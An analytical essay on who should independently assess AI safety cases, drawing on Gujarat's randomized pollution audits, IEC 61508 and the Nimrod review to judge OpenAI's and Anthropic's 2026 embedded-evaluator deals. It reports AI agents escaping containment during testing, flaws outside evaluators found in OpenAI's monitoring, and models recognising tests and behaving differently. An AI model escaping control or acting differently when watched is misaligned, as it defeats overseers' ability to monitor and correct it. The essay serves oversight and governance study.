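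| Competence | The assessor doesn't realise that a filter darkens every image |
| The right to publish | The assessor rejects addition C, and the public learns only that an assessment took place |
| Power over the restart | The vehicle is back in the aisles before the assessor has finished |

A regulator can decide on the restart instead of the assessor, provided it waits for her report. Separating the two jobs may even help, since an assessor will come under more pressure to sign if her signature alone puts the vehicle back to work.

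### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on appointment and payment comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many factories must have an outside auditor measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each plant used to choose its own auditor and pay the fee. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested whether changing this would change the reports. They worked with the regulator on 473 plants and randomly put about half of them under a new system for two years:

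- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
- Other technicians revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements. The researchers called these visits back-checks.

In the second year, they also tied the auditors' pay to their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. For particulates (soot and dust), auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit, when in fact 59 per cent did. Their reports were therefore almost worthless. Even if all of the 41 per cent of plants that complied were among the 93 per cent that auditors passed, a pass raised the probability that a plant complied only from 41 per cent to 44.

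The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. If the cut was the same for particulates, plants with a false clean report would fall from 52 in 100 to about 10 in 100, and a plant with a clean report would have an 80 per cent chance of complying. The same auditors also made fewer false reports under the new system than under the old one, so the difference was not simply due to the old system attracting dishonest people.

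The plants' emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. Presumably they did so because the regulator now had accurate reports and could order a plant to close.

Because plants were selected for the new system by chance, this is strong evidence that the system as a whole worked. It is weaker evidence about any one part, since the plants got random assignment, central payment and back-checks together. A regulator that copied only the central fund might see much less improvement.

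The results transfer best to claims that a second team can check by repeating a measurement. Another technician can repeat the lamp test the next day with the same lamp and camera, but nobody can go back to July and take measurements to check OpenAI's statement that its agents' escape was an "outlier scenario". Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many auditors to assign to them, whereas only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, estimates that a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

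Money also matters less in AI evaluation than it did in Gujarat. METR, one of the nonprofits that studied OpenAI's July incident, says it takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their products. But it needs their permission to study unreleased models, and it has disclosed that this gives it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies." A central fund wouldn't remove that incentive, so someone other than the developer would have to control access to the models as well as the fee.

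### Separation on paper

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, requires more separation between assessor and author as the consequences of failure become more serious. It grades safety functions by *safety integrity level*, from 1 to 4, with level 4 the most demanding.

| Safety integrity level | Who may assess |
|---|---|
| 1 | An independent person |
| 2 | An independent person or, in harder cases, an independent department |
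| 3 | An independent department or, in harder cases, an independent organisation |
| 4 | An independent organisation |

An independent person may work in the same workplace as the engineers, as long as she took no part in the work and isn't responsible for it. A department or organisation counts as independent only if it has separate management and resources. Cases are harder when the designers lack experience with similar designs, or when the design is unusually complex or new. A repair after an unexplained failure is often one of these harder cases, because the failure showed that the designers understood the system less well than they thought.

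IEC 61508 also requires that assessors have access to everyone involved in the work and to all relevant information and equipment. It is less strict about money. The developer can hire the independent organisation itself, and a note in the standard allows a company with a sufficiently separate internal body to use that body instead. (AI has a similar proposal. AVERI, an institute led by the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, defined four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).)

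The loss of a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 shows that organisational separation can achieve little by itself. The aircraft caught fire shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had written its safety case for a Ministry of Defence project team. The independent adviser was QinetiQ, a separate defence company that would have counted as an independent organisation on IEC 61508's scale.

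Haddon-Cave (2009) found in *The Nimrod Review* that BAE Systems had left more than 40 per cent of the hazards open and more than 30 per cent unclassified, without making this clear to its customer. QinetiQ could have discovered this by reading BAE's reports, but it supported the work without reading them and sent an inadequately briefed representative to a key meeting. Haddon-Cave called QinetiQ's approach "lax and compliant". He also found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for more than 30 years. An assessor with separate management can still share such an assumption.

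Anyone relying on an assessment therefore needs to know what the assessor did as well as who employed her. A report could list the documents she read, the tests she chose, her objections and the authors' replies. A regulator could also adapt the back-checks used in Gujarat by occasionally planting an error in a safety case and seeing whether the assessor finds it.

### Dissent inside the company

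OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 include a form of internal assessment. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague writes a "dissent report" on each finished safety case, looking for weaknesses and separately estimating the risk, and the training team must reply. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the training run. If someone finds a problem that may invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI is to start a plan for pausing all affected training.

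The rule about pausing is the most useful of these after a failure because it applies when a finding "may" invalidate the safety case. OpenAI would have to stop before anyone knew whether it did, so its engineers would look for an explanation while the models were off. In July, the engineers blocked the escape routes they knew about and resumed the tests. Under the new rule, OpenAI should have stopped everything immediately after the second escape.

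The dissent report resembles the countercase that a reviewer might write against addition C, and the training team can't ignore it because they have to reply. But its author and all the leaders with a veto work for OpenAI. A veto lets one leader with doubts stop a run over the others' objections, which is useful if the leaders sometimes disagree, but it doesn't help if they all want the model finished by the same date.

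OpenAI's staff had objected before these guidelines existed. The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* reports that, months before the break-in at Hugging Face, two employees emailed executives to say nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said no extra security followed. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company takes such reports seriously and has internal channels for them. A formal dissent report would have put the warning on record, but the executives could still have given the same answer.

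### The dismissal of three researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for its outside evaluators. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about the reason for the dismissals.

OpenAI says the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement reproduced by Financial Express, its research leaders add that an internal investigation found a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. They say the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for doing so. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company suspected a leak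 about its models' internal designs. When its security officers examined the researchers' phones, they saw that some of the three had used disappearing messages in chats with the outside researcher.

The researchers deny leaking anything and say they never received a written explanation of what information they had allegedly mishandled. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says OpenAI told him he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" and calls the firing "pretextual". The researchers' letter says Korbak believed he was following company norms when he contacted the evaluators. Wang says OpenAI told her she was fired for accessing an executive's inbox. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, that she had asked for it to be removed, and that she told the executive immediately when she opened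 a sensitive email by mistake.

Outsiders can't settle this because OpenAI has kept its evidence private, as employers often do, and the researchers have their reputations to defend. Both sides may be partly right. According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its rules for dealing with investigators during the investigation, so a researcher could have shared something in good faith that the company later considered forbidden.

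The dismissals could harm outside assessment even if OpenAI was right about every fact. An employee who knows that the engineers dropped an inconvenient explanation has to decide whether it is safe to tell an assessor. The researchers say their former colleagues are now afraid and unsure what is allowed. Without reopening the three cases, OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing a rule on what staff may tell assessors and promising not to punish anyone who follows it.

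### OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors

On 12 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four have different jobs:

- **Apollo Research** will examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them. It is sending six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
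- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave after training.
- **Goodfire** will study the models' internal workings, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. It also decides on any request for further access, but Transluce can report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

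That restriction could leave out the most relevant models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face incident, because they arose much earlier in development. Readers of a public report confined to released models can't learn from it whether an unreleased model is developing a similar problem.

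thezvi quotes the terms of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless it can establish the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls *attestation*. Suppose an engineer mentions that three other explanations of an incident failed before the company settled on the published one. Apollo can report this if it finds the records. If it doesn't, and OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and how the refusal limits the conclusions.

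There is a reasonable case for attestation, because an engineer can be wrong and a published rumour is hard to take back. The right to disclose a refusal also matters a great deal. METR and Redwood Research had no similar right to disclose redactions independently when they each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* says OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. Readers can't tell whether a topic is missing from the summary because there was nothing to report or because OpenAI removed it.

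Apollo may not always hear from the engineer. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Under IEC 61508, by contrast, assessors have access to everyone involved.

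OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It adds that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Transluce itself says its access is not "employee-like" and calls the pilot a first step. Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, thinks Altman's promise was an "awkward overpromise" that the company is quietly abandoning. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects to OpenAI's control over whom the assessors can interview. (Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

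| Requirement | Gujarat's new system | OpenAI's November agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and pay | Random assignment and a fixed fee from a central fund | OpenAI chooses the organisations; Transluce takes no fee |
| Data | The auditor's own measurements at the plant | Selected models, records and staff |
| Choice of tests | A standard set of measurements | The assessor's own, within an agreed scope |
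| Competence | Back-checks on accuracy | Specialist research organisations |
| Publication | A report to the regulator | Public reports, after any redactions |
| Power to stop operation | The regulator's | OpenAI's own |

The agreement's main weakness for assessing added assumptions is its narrow scope. METR had proposed a broader assessment that would include internal incidents, citing Hugging Face as an example, but the agreement covers only one training run. Apollo will test whether models have tried to undermine their controls during internal use, which could help show whether the events of July were an outlier. But none of the four assessors is assigned to check OpenAI's explanation of those events, and thezvi notes that none will check whether the company follows its own safety practices.

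### Who vouches for the repair?

Outsiders have sometimes found a fault and then had to take the developer's word that it was fixed. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched all the weaknesses they found in its production safeguards, but neither organization had verified the patches.

In April 2026, the AI Security Institute, a British government body, could not properly test the final configuration of OpenAI's model GPT-5.5, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports. OpenAI said it had dealt with a problem in the model's safeguards before release, and that outside testers it had engaged had confirmed this. The institute was financially independent of OpenAI and had plenty of expertise. It lacked only the chance to properly test the repair, which was the part of the argument that had changed.

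Time limits can have the same effect. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had agreed on five business days to examine OpenAI's Astra model but got four, and reduced the scope of its assessment. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for such work cited by NPR, at least 20 business days are often necessary. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research says evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. An assessor with so little time will probably reuse existing tests, which predate the failure.

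It would help to have a rule that whoever finds a fault can test the repair before the developer relies on it. Testing would take a few days, and the assessor would already know how to reproduce the fault.

### Accenture and Anthropic

Anthropic has offered broader access but has faced a different objection, about its evaluator's business ties. In September it appointed the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with access comparable to an employee's. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

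Accenture receives a fee for the assessment, and it also has a business helping clients adopt Anthropic's models. A report that damaged sales of those models could damage that business too. This can matter even if the firm is honest, because whoever at Accenture decides whether an explanation is good enough will know which answer is easier for her colleagues. NPR found that the companies' press releases did not mention the possible conflict of interest. Anthropic didn't respond to NPR's request for comment, and Accenture referred NPR to the press releases.

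In Accenture's favour, a very large firm can survive losing one client, while a small nonprofit that loses its access to AI companies may have nothing left to study. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for access, reporting and funding, and it has talked with nonprofits about pilots they would fund themselves. In October it announced a deal to give METR's staff employee-like access, except to some information such as the designs of its models, according to The Wall Street Journal.

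Refusing payment doesn't make a report fully independent either. When METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 without pay, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. For an earlier evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post.

Under Gujarat's solution, all the developers would pay into a common fund and somebody else would choose the assessors. Choosing at random might not always be sensible with so few qualified organisations, but at least a developer could not reward or punish an assessor by deciding whether to renew its contract.

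### Do outsiders know enough?

Developers can object that outsiders don't understand their systems well enough to judge an explanation. For example, an engineer who has worked on the warehouse vehicle for years knows that the camera's housing leaks in humid weather. Without that knowledge, a new assessor may waste a week on something the engineer could have ruled out in a minute.

The analysis of the Hugging Face incident gives this objection some support. The outside researchers spent six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

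But access was limited to six days, and an assessor with six months would know more. An assessor also usually only has to check a cause that the engineers propose. This takes less knowledge than finding the cause herself, which the objection assumes she has to do. For example, she can see that a camera stops working under a lamp without knowing how to design one.

Outsiders can also find flaws that insiders have missed. In the summer pilot, two researchers from different nonprofits found several new flaws in OpenAI's monitoring in about three weeks, although its designers knew the system far better. OpenAI was still expanding the system at the time. Familiarity may be part of the reason insiders miss flaws, since the Nimrod's long service seems to have made people less curious about its dangers.

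The objection is strongest when an assessor must decide whether a list of possible causes is complete. She needs the engineers' help for that, which is a reason to let her talk to them freely. She could also recruit people who used to work for developers. Robin Bloomfield, who co-wrote Assurance 2.0, told NPR that assessors need expertise and that this will probably mean "their careers have crossed" with those of the people they assess. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Such ties are manageable if assessors disclose them and stay away from work they have a stake in. OpenAI's protocols for the November agreements include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

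Bloomfield's point has a limit, because a former employee of the developer may share the developer's assumptions. A good team would therefore include both someone who knows the system and someone new to it.

Developers also worry that assessors will pass trade secrets to rivals. This is a fair reason to supervise assessors, but a weaker one to withhold records from them. In the summer pilot, the researchers worked on OpenAI's own devices, which never left the building. A developer that can protect its secrets this way has less reason to hide how it arrived at an explanation.

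Nobody, inside or outside, has very good tools for this work yet. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether test results hold outside the test settings. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, and may behave differently when they recognise one. Even a fully independent assessor's approval should therefore count for less with an AI model than with a camera.

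### Who can keep the system switched off?

In Gujarat, accurate reports went to a regulator that could close a plant. Assessors at AI companies have no such power, and the people who receive their reports mostly work for the developer. OpenAI's November post on managing risk says that a model needs a safety review before each new stage of development or use, and that the company's decisions "may be reviewed" with an internal advisory group and overseen by the foundation's safety committee. Although "may" is useful in a rule about when to pause, here it lets management decide whether to seek oversight.

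That committee is the nearest thing OpenAI has to an outside authority. It is part of the nonprofit that controls the company, and it will see Transluce's findings without redactions. Transluce can also take disputes to it. When OpenAI restructured, state attorneys general obtained commitments about its safety decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, argues that these commitments cover the decisions OpenAI's staff made in the summer, including how quickly to resume training after a partial repair. If so, the nonprofit is accountable for the July restart.

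A court may soon examine some of these decisions. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the attorney general's claim that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 showing a "loss of control". These are still allegations, and a lawsuit comes too late to serve as an assessment. But a court can order a company to hand over documents, including earlier versions and emails that no embedded assessor has seen.

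Most other commitments are voluntary. In September the large American developers promised "an independent external auditor or evaluator" in a White House accord, and OpenAI presents its November agreements as part of keeping that promise. Illinois has an audit law for AI developers, so NPR was too sweeping when it reported at about that time that no law required outside evaluations. NPR also reported that the European Union's AI Act only recommends them.

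But a legal duty to have an audit isn't enough. Gujarat had required audits since 1996, but for years plants bought reports saying they complied. Whether Illinois does better will depend on who chooses the auditors, what they can see, and what happens to a system after a bad report.

On 1 December 2026, InfoCom reported that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want companies to prove that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. They didn't say who would enforce this or what part governments would play. They would measure capability partly by how well a model predicts text. The scores OpenAI has published for its own models come from its internal code, and outsiders can't verify them. Under such a rule, the developer would write the safety case and also report whether its model had reached the level that requires one.
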